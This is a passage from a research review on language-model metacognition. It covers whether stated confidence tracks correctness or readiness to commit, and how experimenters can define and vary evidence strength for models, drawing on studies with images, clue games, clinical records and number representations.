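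The reply works better for failures than for successes. A model that is 86% confident when the prompt contains everything needed to calculate 65% weighs evidence badly, and there is little reason to expect it to do better with less information. Success is weaker evidence because it shows only that the model can weigh evidence properly when the prompt describes it. To test whether this holds for evidence that a model recalls from memory, researchers would need to know how reliable its memory is on each topic, and no prompt can supply that information.

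The correct probability is also harder to define when the evidence includes a statement from a source. Li and colleagues had a source state the coin's chance of heads, and told the models how often that source had been accurate in the past. Bayes' rule gives a single answer here only with a further assumption about what the source's reports mean when they are inaccurate. The three models that reasoned before answering handled the source differently. After seeing new tosses, Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source and used only the tosses. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. Qwen3.5-122B combined the stated chance with the tosses, based on the source's past accuracy, about as often as it used the tosses alone. Most of these choices are defensible, so a gap between a model's answer and any one calculated posterior could reflect a different reading of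 the problem instead of bad judgment.

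## The case that stated confidence reports readiness to commit

When a prompt supplies all the evidence, anyone can calculate the right confidence. More often, users ask a question without supplying the evidence and want to know how sure the model is of its answer. Kumaran argues in a June 2026 paper that the confidence a model states in these cases reflects how ready it is to stand by the answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

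In the first phase of the experiment, the model answers a question. A separate prompt then shows it the question and its answer and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. The model replies in words, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or with a number from 0 to 100. In the second phase, another prompt shows the same question and answer, and the model either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains, which sends "I don't know". Nothing in the first phase mentions this choice. The design resembles the experiments in which rats waited for a reward after sorting an odour, except that the rats' waiting was itself the measure of their confidence. Here the model states its confidence before choosing, and the experiment tests what that confidence predicts.

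Kumaran compares the ratings with the probability the model gave its chosen option while answering. To calibrate this probability, Kumaran divides the options' logits by a constant, fitted on other questions to make the probabilities match accuracy as closely as possible.

The main measure is the decision-truth gap:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The first term is the probability that a randomly chosen answer the model commits to received higher confidence than a randomly chosen answer it withholds. The second is the type 2 AUROC. A positive gap means that confidence is a better predictor of whether the model commits to an answer than of whether the answer is right.

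Kumaran tested four models without step-by-step reasoning on factual questions with four options (SimpleQA) and harder science questions with ten (MMLU-Pro).

| Model and questions | Correctness AUROC, worded rating | Correctness AUROC, token probability | Gap, worded rating | Gap, numerical rating | Gap, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.62 | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
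| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.53 | 0.66 | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.74 | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.73 | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.67 | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.80 | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.73 | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.71 | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

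The worded ratings have gaps of +0.05 to +0.26, compared with −0.06 to +0.14 for the token probabilities. The ratings are also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65 against 0.62 to 0.80. The clearest case is Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, where the worded ratings separated the answers the model would keep from those it would withhold with an AUROC of 0.80, but were little better than chance at identifying the right ones.

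The contrast has exceptions, since token probabilities also had clear gaps for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA. Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro are uninformative because nearly 99% of them were 100. But the pattern held when the second prompt's wording changed. The standard version included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Without the warning, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of the SimpleQA questions instead of 72%, and its worded ratings still had a gap of +0.18.

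### An honest probability can have a gap too

If a commuter takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, the forecast predicts the umbrella perfectly and the rain imperfectly, but it is still a forecast of rain.

The same can happen with a model. Suppose its confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and it withholds every answer below 75%. Its confidence then predicts its abstentions with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.72, since even answers with 90% confidence are wrong one time in ten. The gap is +0.28, larger than any in the table, even though the model's confidence reflects only its chance of being right.

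Kumaran recognises the problem and sets out two accounts of stated confidence:

Account 1: stated confidence = truth signal + noise

Account 2: stated confidence = truth signal + commitment component

The truth signal is any information the model has about whether its answer is correct, while the commitment component is unrelated to correctness. In both accounts, the model abstains when its stated confidence falls below a threshold, which produces a gap.

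To choose between Account 1 and Account 2, Kumaran uses the token probability as a stand-in for the truth signal. Kumaran predicts each rating from the token probability with a linear regression, then subtracts the prediction from the rating. Kumaran reasons that under Account 1 the remainder is only noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention, while under Account 2 it should predict abstention but not correctness.

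The results look like Account 2. For the worded ratings, the remainder predicted abstention in all eight cases, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. After the reverse subtraction, which removes from the token probability whatever the rating predicts, the remainder still predicted both abstention (median AUROC 0.63) and correctness (0.69).

This does not rule out Account 1, because the noise in that account also predicts abstention. The threshold applies to the sum of the truth signal and the noise, so an answer whose noise term happens to be low is more likely to fall below it. If the two terms are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, and the model abstains on half its answers, the noise alone predicts abstention with an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83, and correctness with an AUROC of 0.5. Noise alone could therefore easily produce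 Kumaran's 0.64 and 0.49. The two accounts use the same equation and differ only in what they call the second term.

Kumaran's prediction for Account 1 holds if the noise enters only when the model turns its judgment into a word or a number. The second prompt doesn't include the rating, so such noise could not affect the decision to commit. The results count against this version of Account 1, but they don't rule out one in which the model misjudges its answer, then reports the misjudgment and acts on it. Its stated confidence would then be a sincere but poor estimate of correctness.

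Kumaran also argues from cases where the remainder's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, meaning that lower remainders went with more accurate answers, but tied ratings alone can produce this result. Among answers with the same rating, the subtraction leaves the lowest remainder for those with the highest token probability, which are the most likely to be right. The extreme case is Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro, almost all of which were tied at 100. The remainder's AUROC there was 0.22, close to one minus the token probability's AUROC of 0.80. Ties also lower the remainder's AUROC for abstention, so they cannot explain the 0.64. However, they could hide a little information about whether an answer is right that the ratings contain and the token probability lacks.

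Another weakness of the comparison with token probabilities is that the two kinds of confidence differ in timing as well as form. The model gives its rating and makes its decision after a prompt that displays its answer, while the token probability comes from the moment before it answers. P(true) would help here because it is a token probability measured after the answer. If P(true) showed the same gap as the ratings, the gap would come from looking back at an answer, not from putting confidence into words.

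Changing the stakes would be a more direct test of readiness to commit. Researchers could ask for the rating in a prompt that also says a wrong answer would have serious consequences. This warning is a good reason to withhold an answer, but it isn't evidence that the answer is wrong, so if the ratings fell, they would be measuring readiness. Such warnings can be strong enough for this test, since Servajean and Servajean used them to move GPT-5's criterion a long way.

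The behavioural finding matters to users whichever account is right, because "almost certain" from these models better predicts whether the model will stand by an answer than whether the answer is true.

### Models that reason first

Kumaran repeated the experiment on four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-oss-120B) and added two harder sets of questions, SuperGPQA-hard and Humanity's Last Exam. The worded ratings had a positive gap in 15 of 16 cases, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gap was negative and the ratings hardly varied.

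Ratings could detect errors moderately well even when the gap was large. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-oss-120B's ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77 and abstention with an AUROC of 0.96. Some models in the *Metacognitive Profile Atlas* also did far better than Kumaran's four non-reasoning models, so the near-chance figures for Gemma 4 and GPT-4o should not be treated as typical.

The contrast with token probabilities is much weaker here. Kumaran had them for only seven of the 16 cases, and read them near or after the end of the reasoning, when the model has often settled on an answer. In four of the seven, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did. Kumaran therefore treats token probability as only a partial reference for these models. There is also a new reason for ratings and decisions to agree, because both prompts include the model's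 written reasoning. Confidently worded reasoning could raise both the rating and the willingness to commit, even if the reasoning is wrong.

A model's willingness to commit can differ greatly from its accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen got 9% of the questions right but committed to about three quarters of its answers.

### Where the rating comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues experimented on models' internal activity and concluded that stated confidence is not simply the token probability put into words. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions and found that the model forms its confidence at the line break right after its answer, then later retrieves it for the rating.

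Several interventions support this. When the researchers copied the activity at the line break from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Stopping the position that produces the rating from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Cutting its access to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings in a version with a short prompt. Interventions at the position just before the answer, where the model produces the scores for the answer's first token, had no effect on the rating.

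Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take the difference as a sign of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But activity that explains more of the rating need not contain more information about whether the answer is correct. The average token probability predicted correctness slightly better than the rating did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. The additional variance explained by the activity could reflect a judgment of quality, a readiness to commit, or a reaction to irrelevant features of the question.

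Kumaran's June paper examines the same position in Gemma 4, before the model has seen any prompt about abstaining. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, predicted the later decision to commit or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer options, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appears later. Gemma 3 gave similar results, with 0.95 and 0.64 after the answer.

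The decision is unsurprisingly easier to predict than correctness. The model will work out its decision from the same question and answer that the probe's input already reflects, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have. An honest model with gaps in its knowledge would show the same difference.

Kumaran also found that the probes for the decision and for correctness rely on almost perpendicular directions in the model's activity, which suggests that the model represents the two separately. Gemma 4's behaviour already implied this, since it abstained on 14% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones, so the decision had little to do with correctness. Along the decision direction, the trials formed two clusters, which looks more like a yes-or-no decision than a graded estimate. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the trials, close to the abstention rate of 15.3%. However,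 some of the separation may come from the fitting, because a classifier with thousands of inputs can separate 2,000 labelled trials even when the underlying signal is continuous.

The last experiment on Gemma 4 tested whether a signal specific to stated confidence influences the decision to abstain. Kumaran took the direction in the model's activity that distinguishes high from low stated confidence and removed the part it shares with the token probability. Pushing the activity towards low confidence along the remaining direction made the model abstain more often. Pushing the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. So a signal specific to stated confidence influences the decision, though that signal could still be the model's mistaken estimate of its accuracy. Kumaran could not run a clean version of the experiment in Gemma 3, because its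 directions for stated confidence and token probability largely coincide (a cosine similarity of about 0.80, where 1 means identical). The degree to which the two are separate may therefore vary between models.

These results do count against a simpler explanation of why stated confidence is often uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls the problem a readout failure, meaning that the model has a useful internal signal but does not express it in words. Its evidence is that probes predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence is near chance. If the problem were only in the readout, the uninformative part of a rating should be unrelated to what the model does next. In Kumaran's data the two are related, so at least some of the problem must arise before the model puts its confidence into words.

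### What drives the decision to answer

If stated confidence tracks readiness to commit, its value depends on what that readiness tracks. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, an earlier study by Kumaran and colleagues, gives part of the answer. In all four models tested, stated confidence and token probability each helped predict abstention even after accounting for the other. The two correlated only modestly, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

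When the same study steered Gemma 3's internal activity from low to high confidence, the model's abstention rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The answers it gave only in the high-confidence condition must have been right about half the time, which is not much less often than those it gave in both conditions. The direction used for steering came from token probabilities, which suggests that signals other than stated confidence can also affect willingness to answer much more than accuracy.

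Explicit instructions controlled abstention only loosely. The researchers told models to abstain when their confidence was below a given percentage. When GPT-4o's calibrated token probability was 80%, it abstained half the time at an instructed threshold of only 46%, so it was far too cautious, as Qwen was in the contrast task.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) infers confidence from a model's choices instead of asking the model to state it. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions, then either answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate. The aim is for the two to get as many right as possible. A model that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong should delegate those.

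Ackerman compared the choices with the model's answers to the same questions in an earlier test. The analysis controlled for cues that a question is hard, such as its topic, its length and, where token probabilities were available, the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across four sets of questions and 17 models from 2024 and 2025, the partial correlation between answering correctly in the earlier test and choosing to answer in the game never exceeded 0.3. The correlation between the choices and the spread of the model's token probabilities in the earlier test reached nearly 0.5. The choices were thus more closely related to the model's uncertainty than to whether its earlier answers were correct, though neither link was strong.

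The cues often had just as much influence, and models sometimes responded to them in the wrong direction. Several delegated more when a question asked for a number, although they did better than average on such questions. Some models also tended not to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and this tendency was strongest in GPT-5. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better with the teammate than the better of the two would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

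Ackerman did not collect confidence ratings, so the game does not test Kumaran's view directly, but it does suggest that the commitment component might reflect how difficult a question looks. Apparent difficulty could lower both the rating and the willingness to answer, which would produce the gap without any separate readiness signal. On SimpleQA, Kumaran controlled for each question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly over 20 attempts, and this made little difference. But Ackerman's results concern how hard a question looks, which can differ from how hard it is. Adding Ackerman's controls to Kumaran's analysis would show how much of the gap remains.

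### Ratings on a graded scale

Kumaran's claim is about the ratings a model gives its own answers, and it should not extend to every probability a model states. In a test by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave exact posterior probabilities, which a readiness to commit could not have produced, though in that test the probability was itself the answer.

Kumaran's benchmarks do not vary evidence strength. Their questions differ in difficulty, but a hard chemistry question is not a weaker version of an easy history question, and nobody knows how much evidence a model has for either. The study therefore cannot show how stated confidence changes as the evidence for an answer increases in known steps. A rating with a large decision-truth gap could rise smoothly with the evidence, or it could stay low until the model was ready to commit and then jump.

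The two clusters in Gemma 4's activity hint at a jump. Adding confidence ratings to the contrast task would test this. If the ratings reflect readiness to commit, they should change most sharply near the level of evidence at which the model starts to commit, and a warning that mistakes have serious consequences should shift that point. If they estimate the chance of being right, they should track accuracy, and the warning should not change them.

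## What counts as evidence strength for a model

Adding confidence ratings to the contrast task is straightforward because contrast already gives the experimenter a scale of evidence strength. Most questions have no such scale, and one that an experimenter invents may not match whatever governs the model's answers. If the model's confidence then seems to rise too slowly as evidence increases, the problem may be the invented scale rather than the model's confidence.

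Experimenters vary the strength of evidence in two ways. They can change how far it favours one answer, for example by giving one patch more contrast than the other. They can also degrade the whole stimulus with blur or noise. This removes information without favouring either answer, so it mainly lowers the weight of the evidence. An observer who notices the blur should be less confident in every answer, which may be why the folded-X pattern was missing from the blurred CLEVR scenes.

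The same physical quantity can be evidence for a particular answer or only make the image easier to read, depending on the question. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) asks models whether an image contains a visible pattern, so extra contrast is evidence for "yes". If the question were whether the stripes lean left or right, extra contrast would make them easier to see but wouldn't favor either answer.

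The study fits the share of "yes" answers at contrast c with the curve

P(yes) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)

where α is the contrast at which the model says "yes" 63% of the time. The curve starts at zero, so it has no room for false alarms on blank images. A prompt that made a model readier to say "yes" would lower α, and the model would appear to see better. Computing d′ from the answers to blank and patterned images would separate the two effects.

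### Distorted images

Researchers were varying the signal strength of images shown to neural networks well before they asked language models for confidence ratings. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, 2018) compared people with three image classifiers on twelve kinds of distortion, using 83,000 human trials. People handled nearly all the distortions better than the networks did, and the networks' errors became less like human errors as the signal weakened.

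Networks retrained on one distortion beat people on that distortion but did very badly on others. How much a given amount of noise reduces the evidence available to a network therefore depends on which distortions the network was trained on.

People are also a poor guide to which images a network will find hard. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured whether two observers get the same images wrong more often than chance would predict:

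κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% correct and the networks 54%, so two observers with these scores and unrelated errors would agree on 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46, or 52%, of the images. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than this chance level. Between people and networks, κ was close to 0 for line drawings and for images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another.

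These classifiers are much older than today's vision-language models, which may resemble people more closely. But an experimenter who sorts images into "easy" and "hard" by eye is still guessing which ones are hard for the model. The experimenter can avoid this by measuring the model's accuracy at each level.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) extended this kind of test to confidence in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty. They found that calibration worsened as the images became more corrupted, which means the classifiers' confidence did not fall in step with their accuracy as information was lost.

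### Ducks and rabbits

A picture that is partly a duck and partly a rabbit gives evidence for two answers, and an experimenter can shift the balance gradually. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) made such pictures with an image generator. A model called CLIP encodes a text prompt as a list of numbers, which the generator uses to make a picture. The researchers mixed the numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30% to 70% rabbit. They also used six levels of the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strictly the generator follows the prompt. They made ten pictures for each combination, or 300 in total.

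Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight image classifiers processed the same pictures, and the researchers fitted the same logistic psychometric function to people and classifiers. The table shows the proportion of rabbit in the mixture at which each observer was equally likely to give either answer, and the slope of the curve at that point. With a slope of 6, one more percentage point of rabbit raises the chance of a "rabbit" answer by about six percentage points.

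| Observer | Equal point, guidance 2.5 | Equal point, guidance 15 | Slope, guidance 2.5 | Slope, guidance 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% rabbit | 49% rabbit | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 40% | 44% | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 43% | 45% | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| AlexNet | 36% | 46% | 3.2 | 3.9 |

People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" near the middle of the scale, while the classifiers switched at a lower percentage of rabbit. An experimenter who treated 50% as no evidence would be nearly right for people but would often be giving the classifiers evidence for "rabbit". The slopes show that the same step on the scale can also represent different amounts of evidence. Moving from 40% to 60% rabbit changed people's answers much more at high guidance than at low guidance.

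The classifiers' lean towards rabbits may come partly from their labels. They choose among 1,000 categories. The researchers counted only two of these as ducks, "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", and three as rabbits or hares. A generic duck may fit neither duck label well. The classifiers leaned less in a second experiment with elephants and rabbits, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

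The slopes should also be interpreted with some caution. Classifiers give probabilities, so Hu and colleagues used each probability to draw a random answer, imitating a human choice, and a different rule would have produced different slopes. Most of the slopes they report also lie above the upper end of their own 95% intervals, which suggests a problem in how they calculated the slopes or the intervals.

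Kumaran and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty in their shape task by measuring evidence as distance from each model's own boundary between "angular" and "round". Doing the same with duck-rabbit images would correct the midpoint but not the spacing of the steps.

### Clues revealed one at a time

An experimenter can strengthen the evidence in a text step by step by adding clues. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one language model give hints about a secret object or city and another guess after each hint. They kept only the games in which the guesser ended with the correct answer and judged that no other answer fitted. They then replayed these conversations unchanged to four open models, asked each for its best guess at every turn, and measured its confidence in that guess. The city game had 223 cities and 1,625 turns.

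The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how consistently confidence rose from turn to turn. Every pair of turns in a game counts as +1 if confidence was higher at the later turn, −1 if it was lower and 0 if it was the same, and τ is the average. A τ of 1 means confidence rose at every turn.

They also checked whether confidence rose merely because the conversation got longer. They replaced a real clue with a placebo, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" with the answer "Yes". The table gives results for the city game. The last two columns show the change in confidence, in percentage points, averaged over all four models.

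| Confidence measure | τ, Llama 3.1 70B | τ, Qwen2.5 72B | Change after a clue | Change after a placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.17 | 0.53 | +2.4 | −0.1 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.18 | 0.79 | +5.7 | −0.2 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.03 | 0.13 | +9.8 | −1.8 |
| P(true) | 0.03 | 0.55 | +14.1 | +5.6 |
| P(sufficient) | 0.82 | 0.84 | +3.6 | −10.7 |

The researchers devised P(sufficient), the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the clues are enough to show that its answer is the only possible one. P(sufficient) rose most consistently over the game, while P(true) rose after placebos as well as real clues. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, a placebo raised P(true) by 14.6 points, half as much as a real clue.

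A placebo does not change the evidence, so confidence should stay the same after one. P(sufficient) instead fell, with a large drop of 21 points in the smallest Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues treat this fall as a strength because it shows that the measure does not simply follow the length of the conversation. In the largest Qwen model, however, P(sufficient) fell by 11.8 points after a placebo and by 13.0 points after a real clue. The measure therefore tracks the course of a whole game better than what a particular turn adds.

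The number of turns measures evidence strength only roughly, because some clues rule out more cities than others. "Asia" rules out most of the world's cities, while "inland" may rule out only half of those left. Counting the remaining candidates would be better. Confidence in any one city should be 5% if 20 equally likely cities fit the clues, and 25% if only 4 do. By that standard, most of the models' stated confidence was far too high. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model guessed right on 19% of turns in the city game, but its stated confidence was typically above 70%.

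Even a perfect observer should not always score a τ of 1. Suppose the clues so far make Jakarta 60% likely and Bogor 40%, and the next clue makes the two equally likely. Confidence in the best guess should fall from 60% to 50%, although the observer knows more. More clues raise an ideal observer's confidence in its best guess on average, but not every time. Ties also lower τ, which penalises models that report round numbers. A model that reports 80%, 80%, 90%, 90% and 90% never becomes less confident, but its τ is only 0.6.

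When the researchers tracked confidence in the true answer, which the clues should support more steadily, every measure rose more consistently in nearly every case. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the city game, the τ of P(true) rose from 0.03 to 0.26. The models had therefore seemed not to follow the evidence partly because the researchers were measuring support for a guess that the clues counted against.

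Format also mattered. When the researchers condensed the same clues into a summary, accuracy barely changed, but the smallest Qwen model's P(sufficient) in the object game fell from 63% to 13%. Results in the coin-toss experiments similarly depended on whether the prompt gave a record or a summary. An evidence scale for text therefore has to fix the format as well as the content.

### Changing patient records

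Medical cases let researchers vary the direction of the evidence and the amount of information separately. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* uses invented patients who have either Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. The cases span five levels, from strong evidence for one diagnosis to strong evidence for the other. At each level, the information is clear, conflicting or partly missing.

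GPT-4.1-nano, the main model in the study, was 85% confident on average when the evidence was strong and clear, 81% to 85% when it was moderate and clear, and 70% when it favoured neither side. Leaving out information such as test results or a relative's account lowered confidence by 6 to 16 points, depending on the level of evidence. This was a larger effect than going from strong to moderate evidence in the clear cases, which lowered confidence by 4 points at most.

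The model did worst when moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline was mixed with conflicting signs. It got only four of nine trials right but was 73% confident on average. It also tended to choose depression when the evidence was balanced. Both results could mean that its point of subjective equality lies on the Alzheimer's side of the experimenter's zero. The "moderate" label comes from the experimenter's own symptom weights, not from a clinical guideline. If the model gives low mood more weight than the experimenter did, a case labelled moderate evidence for Alzheimer's could be close to balanced for the model. Its high confidence would still be a mistake, but of a different kind. The nine trials used only three cases, too few to show whether this happened.

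*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) measured evidence strength in physical units instead of symptom weights. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B the records of intensive-care patients and asked for the risk that each would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then showed it an altered set of new measurements, keeping the earlier record and the model's earlier estimate the same. For each of 4,545 cases, they tested three sizes of change in both directions.

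| Step | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen supply | Risk after worsening | Risk after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 points | 1 litre/min | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 points | 2 litres/min | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | 14 | 7 points | 4 litres/min | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

Two controls show that the model was responding to the changes in the measurements and not to the extra text. When the new text said that no measurements were available, the estimate did not change. When it repeated the old measurements, the estimate stayed the same in 97% of cases and moved by 0.7 points on average.

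Zeng and Zhang conclude that the model responds more strongly to worsening values than to improving ones. For moderate and strong changes, the difference remains after they adjust for the fact that an estimate of 30% has more room to rise than to fall. But the worsening and improving changes may not have been the same size. A patient whose oxygen saturation is 96% can lose seven points but gain only four. For a patient who normally takes 18 breaths a minute, taking 14 more is alarming, but taking 14 fewer is not an improvement. The researchers kept the altered values within physiological limits, so for patients near the healthy range the improvements must have been smaller than the deteriorations. Repeating the analysis only for patients who had room to change equally in both directions would show how much of the asymmetry comes from the model.

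The model responded to evidence in an orderly way but was still not good at the task. On the original records, its risk estimates separated patients who soon needed a ventilator from the rest with an AUROC of 0.545. Its Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

The model's earlier risk estimate also acted as evidence. When Zeng and Zhang kept the measurements fixed and changed only the earlier estimate in the prompt, from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26 points. An experiment that adds evidence over several turns therefore has to control the model's previous answers, or it will partly measure their influence on the next one.

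Comparing strong and weak evidence at the same point in the same record removes many of these problems. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) does this with misleading clinical findings. The stronger version raised belief in the wrong diagnosis by 11 to 25 points more than the weaker version, depending on the model. It also made the wrong diagnosis 22 to 35 points more common as the final answer in every model except Qwen3-8B. Some of the difference in belief remained after the models had seen all the genuine evidence.

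### When stated confidence and output scores disagree

Evidence can also vary in how trustworthy it appears. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o science questions, each with a passage that contained the right answer. They wrote stronger and weaker versions of the passages in four ways:

- a reputable source or an anonymous online post
- specific details or general remarks
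- recent findings or older ones
- a controlled experiment or a witness's observation

Stated confidence (p = 0.015) and agreement between repeated answers (p = 0.038) were higher with the stronger versions, but token probability was not. The token probability result seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models' output scores followed the evidence closely in simple visual tasks.

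The two studies varied different aspects of the evidence. A larger contrast difference favours one answer more strongly. A better source gives the same answer as a worse one and only makes that answer more reliable, so Kim and colleagues mostly changed the weight of the evidence. Both versions of their passages contained the right answer, so a model that copied it could give it a very high probability with either one.

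The measurement scales also differ. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the difference between two logits, which has no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 100%. A rise in the logit difference from 0 to 2 takes the probability of the favoured answer from 50% to 88%, but a rise from 6 to 8 takes it only from 99.75% to 99.97%. An average of token probabilities would barely change in the second case, although the logit difference rises by the same amount. The probability of an open-ended answer also depends on its wording.

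The choice of models could also matter, since Kim and colleagues used two OpenAI models from 2024 and no model appears in both studies. But another comparison in Kim and colleagues' study gives some support to the first two explanations. When the models had a helpful passage rather than none, token probability tended to rise, along with stated confidence. The token probabilities of these models could therefore respond to evidence, at least when it helped to identify the answer.

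The models stated more confidence but were less accurate with the reputable sources and the detailed passages than with the weaker versions. So the passages that the experimenters considered stronger were not always more useful to the model. In a separate test with arithmetic problems, a misleading explanation raised GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. Stated confidence may depend as much on the presence of a convincing passage as on what the passage supports.

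Models seem to show the opposite disagreement when they judge how well established a medical claim is. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) uses 45,134 clinical claims with formal grades for the quality of their evidence. Researchers could recover the strength of the evidence from the models' internal activity, but not from the grades the models stated. A phrase such as "according to an anonymous post" is an explicit cue to how far a passage should be trusted. Without such a cue, a model's internal activity may reflect the quality of the evidence even when its answers do not.

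A two-choice experiment could test these explanations together. Suppose some reports say that a river flooded in March and others say April. Researchers could vary the number of reports supporting each month and, separately, whether the reports come from a weather service or from anonymous posts. They would record the logit difference and the stated confidence on every trial. If the logit difference changed with the number of reports but not with their source, the conflict would come from the kind of evidence. If it changed with both, the more likely causes would be the copied answers and the ceiling on probabilities in the earlier study.

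### How numbers are spaced inside a model

Even when a model is given exact numbers, equal differences between them may not be equal steps of evidence for it. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference that people can notice between two quantities is a fixed proportion of their size. Someone who can just tell 10 from 12 should just be able to tell 100 from about 120. This proportion, here 20%, is called the Weber fraction.

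*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for this kind of compression inside language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Cacioli gave the models sentences containing 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and measured the spacing between the numbers in the models' internal activity. The spacing fitted a logarithmic scale better than a linear one in every layer of the main analysis, which covered the later half of two models. The same was true of durations and physical distances.

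On a logarithmic scale, the distance between two numbers depends on their ratio. The distance between 20 and 30 is ln(30/20), or 0.41, while the distance between 820 and 830 is 0.012, about 33 times smaller. If a model uses such a scale, an experimenter who measured the strength of evidence as 10 for both pairs would find the model much less sensitive to the second pair, and might wrongly conclude that it was ignoring evidence. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this particular problem in their city task by using the logarithm of the population ratio.

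A model could have an orderly internal scale and still compare quantities poorly. When asked which of two numbers was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 75% of the time on pairs that differed by 5% and 89% of the time when one number was three times the other. Its Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range, though the 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral-7B-Instruct had a similar internal scale, but its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers than on their ratio. Both models performed at chance when comparing durations or distances.

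The models may have failed on durations and distances because they had trouble converting units, not comparing sizes. The questions mixed units, so a model had to compare "1 year" with "200 days", for example, and equal durations in different units were not close together on the models' internal scales. Cacioli planned a single-unit version but did not run it. The form of the question can also move a model from guessing to near-perfect performance, as Mistral scored 50% on plain pairs of digits in one part of the study and at least 97% in another.

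A more direct test supports the distinction between having an orderly scale and using it. Cacioli pushed the models' internal activity along the direction that distinguishes small numbers from large ones. In an early layer of Llama, this changed the model's answers about four times as much as pushing in a random direction. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. The later layers could still use number size in a way this test misses. But a neat scale in a model's activity doesn't show that the scale governs its answers, so behaviour is a safer basis for choosing an experiment's units.

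### Plotting confidence against performance

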